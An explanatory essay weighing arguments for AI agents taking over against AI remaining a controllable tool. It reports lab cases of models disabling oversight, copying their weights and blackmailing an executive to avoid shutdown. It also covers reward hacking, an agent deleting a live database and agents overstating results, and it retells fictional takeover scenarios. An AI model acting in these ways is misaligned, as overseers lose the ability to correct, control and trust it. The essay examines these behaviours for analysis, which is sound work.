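# Will AI agents take over, or remain powerful but limited tools?

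## What would count as a takeover, and what would count as a limited tool?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools, without a person directing each step. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search files, run programs, read the results and keep working. Some researchers expect agents to escape human control and seize power, possibly within years. Others expect AI to remain a useful tool, limited by its own weaknesses or by the institutions around it.

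In this dispute, a takeover means AI systems gaining power over human affairs that people did not grant and cannot take back. A limited tool is an AI system whose aims, reach and continued operation stay under human control, however capable it is. Neither definition depends on intelligence, so a system that outperforms every living mathematician is still a limited tool if people set its tasks, decide what it can access and can switch it off.

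### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. Every agent combines a model with ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka writes that the model drives the decisions, while the harness supplies context and tools and carries the decisions out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and instructions about permissions. The model then outputs either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

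Suppose an online shop charges full price to customers who enter a valid discount code, and a programmer tells an agent to fix the fault. The model first asks the harness to run the shop's automated tests. The harness runs them and reports that one failed because the price came out at £100 instead of £90. Next the model requests the file that calculates prices. The program recognises the code only in capital letters, and the customers typed it in lower case. The model outputs a correction, the harness writes it to the file, and a second run of the tests succeeds. The model then writes a short message describing the repair, and the loop ends. This job took four tool calls. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds, which may produce more text than the model can take in at once. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

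Human control over an agent depends on particular parts of this machinery. The agent's aims come from the prompt and the model's training. Its reach depends on its tools and permissions. Codex, for instance, has a sandbox that restricts which folders the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The basic loop that keeps an agent running ends only when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing guarantees that it will. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* therefore advises programmers to add a maximum number of turns, a spending limit or a timeout.

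Aims are the hardest of these to pin down. The agent in the shop could have made the tests pass by deleting the one that failed, or by writing "£90" into the program for that single case, but customers would still pay too much. Either would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded instead of doing what was wanted. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can also occur when a model learns the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

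Misalignment does not by itself mean that people have lost control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a system that follows its developers' aims stays controllable, but that safety measures might also control one that does not. For example, a programmer who reviews an agent's edit and sees that it deleted a test can reject the edit. The agent pursued the wrong aim, but the programmer still controlled what it could affect and whether it kept running.

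### Where takeover begins

Most of the research literature uses a broader term than takeover, "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the difference between the two. Only cases where regaining control is impossible match a takeover, and people might be unable to tell whether it was impossible until they had tried every way of regaining control.

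*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus on whether it has to be irreversible. It proposed three degrees: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but is still possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A takeover that leaves people alive but without power has no clear place on that scale, and Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because it is so uncertain. Yet this outcome is a central case for many who worry about takeover. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly hold robust control of the world while still depending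 on humans for key physical tasks. She also wrote that what counts as "takeover" is confusing, and she preferred to forecast something more concrete.

The words "did not grant" are harder to apply when people hand over power gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an erosion of control in which companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because rivals do the same, until nobody can withdraw the systems without risking collapse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This erosion meets half of the definition of takeover, since people cannot take the power back but did hand it over. It is better to call it dependence and to keep "takeover" for cases where AI systems acquire power against or beyond what people authorised. Dependence may still turn out to be the larger danger.

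Job automation is the first of three other things that are easier to tell apart from takeover. An agent that does all of a bookkeeper's work displaces the bookkeeper, but the firm's owner still decides whether to run it. METR's well-known chart shows the length of tasks that AI can complete, and readers have taken it as a forecast of mass unemployment and of catastrophe. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart measures neither the number of jobs AI can displace nor the likelihood of a takeover.

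In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm and it does what they ask, so any power gained goes to that person. Someone might also deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, a possibility the *International AI Safety Report* treats seriously. That would begin as misuse but become a takeover if the system also escaped that person's control.

Accidents are closer to the boundary between a limited tool and a takeover. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which cites that case, reports experiments on how agents overstep limits while doing legitimate, solvable tasks. Weakening an agent's constraints or giving it an opportunity for an unsafe action did little harm alone, but the two together led to violations across different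 models and kinds of work. These are failures of control, but the agent gains no lasting power, because the owner can withdraw its access and begin repairs. Stix and colleagues warn that a pure malfunction, with no misaligned aim behind it, could still be catastrophic in a system with wide enough access. Even if such a malfunction blacked out a continent, it would not be a takeover.

### Five steps from tool to takeover

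The distance between the shop's repair agent and an AI system that rules over people divides into five steps.

1. The agent carries out single requests. The programmer asks for one repair, inspects it and asks for the next.
2. The agent finishes long tasks unsupervised. The programmer hands over a list of forty faults on Friday and reads the results on Monday.
3. The agent acts against instructions. Told to leave the customer database alone, it changes the database anyway because that makes a repair easier.
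4. The agent persists when people try to stop it. The programmer cancels the job, but the agent has disabled the monitoring software or copied itself to another machine, and it keeps running.
5. AI systems hold power that people cannot take back. The programmer, the company and the government have all tried, and failed.

The first two steps concern what an agent can do, and a perfectly obedient agent could reach both. Disobedience first appears at step three, where it may be brief, clumsy and easy to reverse. An agent can reach step three without being very good at step two. At step four, the outcome depends on the people as much as on the agent, because even a weak agent can persist if its operator is careless.

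Where the behaviour happened also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs"; some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one test, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Both are step-four behaviours, but the researchers had created the conditions for them. Outside the laboratory, the models the report covered could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside computer systems are stronger evidence in this respect, because the systems were real.

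### What a takeover would need

The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. A takeover would also require reliability over a long campaign and a secure supply of electricity and hardware.

The first criterion for a takeover is whether an AI agent has the relevant abilities, such as planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and making working copies of itself. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies' findings carried over convincingly from the test setting to real deployment, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.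 The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* says that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Uuk and colleagues doubted that quizzes about a model's self-knowledge could separate knowledge from memorised text, and a model can spot an artificial test without knowing much about itself.

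Sustained reliability is a separate requirement for a takeover. Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are. A takeover would require several abilities in sequence, over a long period, against people who respond, so an ability that appears once in ten attempts may be enough for a demonstration but useless for a takeover. In the laboratory cases that the *International AI Safety Report* surveyed, models that showed such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

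The third requirement is a motive, which here means only a tendency to act in ways that gain or keep power, with or without feelings or consciousness. A person could supply the motive by instruction, or it could arise from misalignment. Cheating on a software test is very different from trying to run the world, and one of the main disputes is whether training that produces the first will also produce the second.

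An agent's opportunity depends on how people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report* breaks opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that administers a cloud computing platform has much more opportunity than one that can write only to a single folder of a shop's website. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system the minimum permissions its task requires, but they expect commercial and strategic pressure to grant more.

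The last criterion is independence from human supply. AI Impacts, a research group, observed that AI runs on electricity from a grid that people operate, so killing everyone would also shut down the AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the ability to keep running without humans, extinction as an objective, control of key physical systems, and the power both to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing.

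Full independence from humans may be far off. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, debated when AI could maintain and expand its own mines, chip factories and power stations without any humans. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance within twenty years below 10% and gave a median of fifty years. He argued that robots are fragile and expensive, and that much of the knowledge in a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replied that companies have strong reasons to train AI on that knowledge.

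Extinction requires this kind of self-sufficiency, but for a takeover it is enough that people cannot cut off the power supply. They might be unable to if AI systems had persuaded or coerced enough of them to keep the power stations running. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human physical labour before there are fully autonomous robot factories, because doing so requires only cognitive advances. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they would refuse.

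### Three meanings of "AI will stay a tool"

People who say that AI will stay a tool may mean any of three things. The first is that capability will stop rising before agents could take over. The second is that developers will design AI systems as tools, which answer a request and stop, instead of as agents with open-ended goals. The third is that society will limit AI's power through law, monitoring and approval requirements, however capable it becomes.

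Each claim can hold while the other two fail. If capability stalled, companies could still give today's agents open-ended goals and broad permissions. If capability kept rising, developers might still sell only systems that return a proof, a diagnosis or a plan for a person to act on. That design would limit AI even in a country with no rules on it. And if developers built more capable open-ended agents, banks and grid operators could still refuse to let them move money or switch circuits without human approval.

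The *International AI Safety Report* describes sceptics who think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These two predictions have to be tested with different evidence. A new record on a difficult test counts against the prediction about capability but not the one about monitoring, while an agent that evades its monitors counts against only the prediction about monitoring.

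### Agents in December 2026

As of December 2026, agents have passed the first step and gone a good way into the second, mostly in work where a computer can check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November report for METR, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Judgment lags behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, although recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group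 Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead its overall index of AI capability.

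## Why do some researchers expect AI agents to take over?

The usual argument for expecting a takeover does not require an AI system to hate people or to crave power for its own sake. It has five premises:

1. Companies will build agents that equal or exceed the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. Competition will lead companies and governments to give these agents autonomy, since an agent that waits for human approval works more slowly than one that does not.
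3. Training does not reliably give agents the aims their developers intend.
4. Most aims make resources and continued operation useful.
5. Agents able to win a conflict with people over control would therefore have reason to start one.

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to cut delivery times, but training has given the agent a slightly different aim, which is to cut the recorded times. More computing power and permission to edit the records would both help it do that. If a manager notices false entries and shuts the agent down, the recorded times will go back up, so the agent has a reason to hide the entries or prevent the shutdown. But if resistance would probably fail, the same aim gives the agent a reason to behave well and wait. By this argument, obedience from weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones would behave.

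The first two premises are predictions about technology and business. Philosophers and alignment researchers (people who study how to give AI systems the intended aims) argue mostly about the other three. The fifth follows less directly from the fourth than its "therefore" implies. An agent that has a reason to start a conflict can have a better reason not to, such as caring about the people who would lose or being able to get what it needs more easily by asking.

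### Why different aims lead to similar means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage, and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, an agent that aims to maximise a factory's output has a reason to stop engineers from changing that aim, because it can predict that the factory would then produce less.

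The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence in 2012 and developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same few instrumental ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why survival is one of them: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is right, greater intelligence would not by itself bring an agent's aims closer to human ones.

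The coffee example doesn't prove as much as the argument needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue power. A still stronger claim is that they will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

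Those who expect a takeover can reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from his values, and that, according to the third premise, training may not give agents such values. This reply is fair, but it makes the fourth premise depend on the third, because instrumental convergence is dangerous only in an agent that gives little or no weight to what people would lose.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

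*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of Bostrom's thesis mathematically. The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

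Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes reward the agent gets without acting, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay permanently or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

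The theorem then compares how many reward functions favour each course of action. For example, a robot can settle permanently in any of three rooms or be permanently off, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other eighteen the optimal policy is to stay on.

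Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single final state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although most don't resemble the game's real scoring.

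This proof counters the objection that people expect machines to avoid being switched off only because they picture them as human. It is weaker evidence for takeover. The result covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, including those a developer would be unlikely to choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and wrote that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

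### Does the theorem apply to trained models?

A trained model has whatever aims its training gave it, and Thorstad objects that counting how many rearrangements of those aims favour staying on does not predict what the model will do. An agent that gets the highest reward from being off will switch itself off, no matter how many rearrangements of its reward function would favour staying on. The count is informative only on the further assumption that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged reward functions instead.

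Thorstad takes the point further with an invented environment called Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then the number of states was a poor guide to behaviour in the original environment too.

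The outside world plausibly offers more outcomes worth caring about than any version of being off, but that is a claim about what agents value, and it does not follow from the theorem.

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which a model hides its aims during training so that it can pursue them later. Carlsmith discussed a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer, because many hidden aims would lead a model to perform well in training and relatively few honest ones would. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers everywhere else, yet the network learned to add. Training heavily favours some solutions over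 others, so a count that treats them all alike predicts the wrong result.

Defenders of counting arguments have replied that researchers should count settings of the network's internal numbers, because far more settings may produce one function than another. That is a better measure, but nobody can yet calculate it for scheming. Turner came to regard his own theorems as irrelevant to whether trained models will scheme.

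Other replies try to bring the mathematics closer to real training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the assumption of optimality and extends the result to many decision procedures that developers could redirect towards different outcomes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This answers the complaint that the original theorem ignored training, but it does not establish which of the consistent goals training tends to select, and the addition example shows how much that matters.

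*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges that the theorems make strong assumptions about agents' goals and circumstances, but finds "something importantly right" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. The better case for applying that idea to trained models rests on how they are trained rather than on the theorems. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains, gaining power often leads to useful results, and developers reward useful results. If developers also penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the model to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it. The same paper cites an experiment in which language models played games, and those fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Researchers can test whether this also happens with real tasks.

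### Carlsmith's 5%

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of the whole argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith first released in 2021. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, which means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

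| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
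| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (for example, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| This scales up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) defines "powerful" systems as those that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, including research, military and political strategy, and persuasion. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

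The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% gives about 12%. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the rest of Carlsmith's numbers gives about 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than twenty years, calls the general problem with such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who splits a prediction into six stages and cautiously gives each a 65% probability will get an overall probability below 8%, whatever the subject. Each stage's probability is also hard to judge because it must assume that the earlier stages have happened. If safe systems have proved much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and companies have strong incentives to deploy something, unintended power-seeking may be far more likely than it seems today. People tend to adjust too little for this when they estimate the later stages.

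Multiplying the premises' probabilities also counts only the scenarios in which every premise holds. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns deployed systems, so it excludes a model that escapes from its developer during testing. On the other hand, a sceptic could add stages at which countermeasures might succeed, which would lower the product. These points don't show that 5% is too low or too high, but they make the figure more useful for showing where people disagree than as a measurement. Thorstad, for example, focuses his criticism on the third and fourth premises, which he says rely on instrumental convergence.

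### Two accounts of how it could happen

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI agents mainly to do AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and by September 2027 research is moving about fifty times as fast as humans could manage alone. The newest model, Agent-4, has been trained mostly to succeed at tasks, and its goals have drifted from those in its written specification. Researchers find evidence that it is manipulating its alignment work so that its successor will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is about two months behind.

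The story has two endings. In one, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which earns officials' trust, receives more and more authority, and later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Once robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, the company isolates Agent-4 and goes back to models whose written reasoning people can check. Humans keep control, although a very small group holds most of it.

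Speed matters most in this story before the takeover begins. The researchers cannot follow work that advances so quickly, and the committee has only weeks to weigh ambiguous evidence. If the same progress took ten years, outside experts could examine Agent-4, and a delay of a few months would set the company back much less. The takeover takes more than two years, and people hand over much of the power themselves because the system deceives them about its aims. That deception makes this a takeover rather than dependence. Ajeya Cotra's account of a takeover also starts inside an AI company. Whether the scenario's mechanism is sound is a separate question from how well its dates have held up.

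Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far less hopeful in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI models instead of designing them, since a training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses or understands the resulting preferences. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes. But humans acquired a taste for things that used to go along with passing on genes, such as sugar and sex, and with better technology they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, a model trained to be helpful might come to value something that accompanied helpfulness in training, and a far more capable version could get more of it without any people around.

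The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the details guesswork but think the outcome is predictable, just as people can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner even if they can't predict the moves.

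Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires less rapid progress than *AI 2027* does, since Sable, the AI in their scenario, does not begin by making itself much more intelligent. Their argument depends on a gap between the last system that engineers can safely test and the first that could defeat them. A method that works on the tested system may fail on the more capable one, and engineers would then have no second attempt. If capability rises in small steps, the two systems will be similar and the lessons from one should mostly carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even a small step can put a model in a situation it has never faced, where it could defeat the engineers.

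*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book offers neither clear premises nor a theory that data could refute. This criticism has some merit when applied to the prediction of extinction, because any contrary evidence from weaker systems can be dismissed as coming from before the gap. The claim about training is easier to test. If training produces aims that merely happened to coincide with good behaviour, that behaviour should often break down in situations unlike those used in training.

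### Does training give models the intended aims?

Thorstad doubts that capable language models will misunderstand their goals as simple systems have. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why. But a model that recognises the right answer in a conversation may not act on it as an agent.

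Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment show the difference. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which the model notes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but decides that its assigned goal of serving American interests justifies it, because it could not serve them if it were shut down. This is nearly the same reasoning as in the coffee example, although the people and the company were fictional and the researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model.

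Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of removing the behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the model initially misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples that also contained careful ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger set.

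The most surprising result came from training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations contained no agents or threats of shutdown, yet they worked as well as a set of staged temptations with about 28 times as much text. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit of behaviour, whereas training directly on temptations had lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

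This evidence bears on the third premise in two ways. It counts against the idea that training can teach only the narrow behaviour it rewards, since training the model to give advice about other people's dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced its own. But it also shows how easily developers can fool themselves. A company that had tried only the direct method and looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged temptations, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

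Kutasov and colleagues think the original behaviour came from gaps in safety training. When a situation resembled the start of a dramatic story, they suggest, the model fell back on patterns from human writing, including science fiction about rebellious machines. In one test, misbehaviour was markedly more common when the AI character had a name other than Claude. This explanation fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of alien preferences, because the bad behaviour looks human. But it offers little reassurance about reliability if changing a name is enough to make a model behave worse.

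OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar approach. Researchers trained a model on documents about AIs behaving well or badly before the later stages of its training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, but they used reinforcement learning tasks aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's version is closer to what happens when a company trains a model mainly to solve hard problems, so its result is more worrying for agents.

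By December 2026 Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was describing similar problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes a misaligned aim harder to spot. His account is compatible with the findings from May, when Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over well on some tests but warned that those methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encouraged it. Lindsey was writing about training as a whole, after Claude models had attacked real computer systems.

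Developers are better at correcting failures they already know about. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. However, all ten problems already had public tests, and no such test exists for a hidden aim.

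The third premise holds up well as a claim about reliability, but the stronger claim that training will leave agents indifferent to human welfare has much less support. Misbehaviour in ordinary use is mostly petty. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that overstate their results and sometimes persuade reviewers that they have finished work they have not done. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Someone can hold both views because the fifth premise concerns agents that could win a conflict with people. No current model has been in that position, so none of these results, good or bad, come from the case that matters most.

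## Why do others expect AI to remain a powerful but limited tool?

The best-known case for expecting AI to stay under human control is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They do not assume that models will have the aims their developers intend. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and expect AI to spread as those did, over decades, through many separate decisions by people and organisations about where to use it, each of which is a chance to limit what AI can do.

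In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Unlike sceptics who argue that capability will stall, they accept that it will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think society can limit AI's power anyway. Many readers have nevertheless taken their original essay as a prediction that AI will stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed people who had expected more, and Narayanan and Kapoor used the guide to warn these new admirers that they might have misunderstood it.

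### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads those products into everyday use, beginning with individual users and later requiring organisations and laws to change. The table follows Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

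| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether it helps professionals | Models that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety concerns hold them back |
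| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The argument depends least on slow invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer, especially where mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but that process took more than two decades. Because crashes kill people, each round of practice on real roads can be only a little more ambitious than the last.

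Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. The example is better evidence of unreliability than of caution, because hospitals were using the tool before outside researchers exposed the fault.

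### Why factories took decades to reorganise

Electricity is the essay's main example of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Early buyers of electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept everything else, so they gained little.

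The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production and design the building around them. They also had to manage, hire and train workers differently, and nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work. Steam and computers followed a similar pattern. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought its gains only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small share of the economy (summarised in IMF, 2025). Computers required companies to reorganise their administration.

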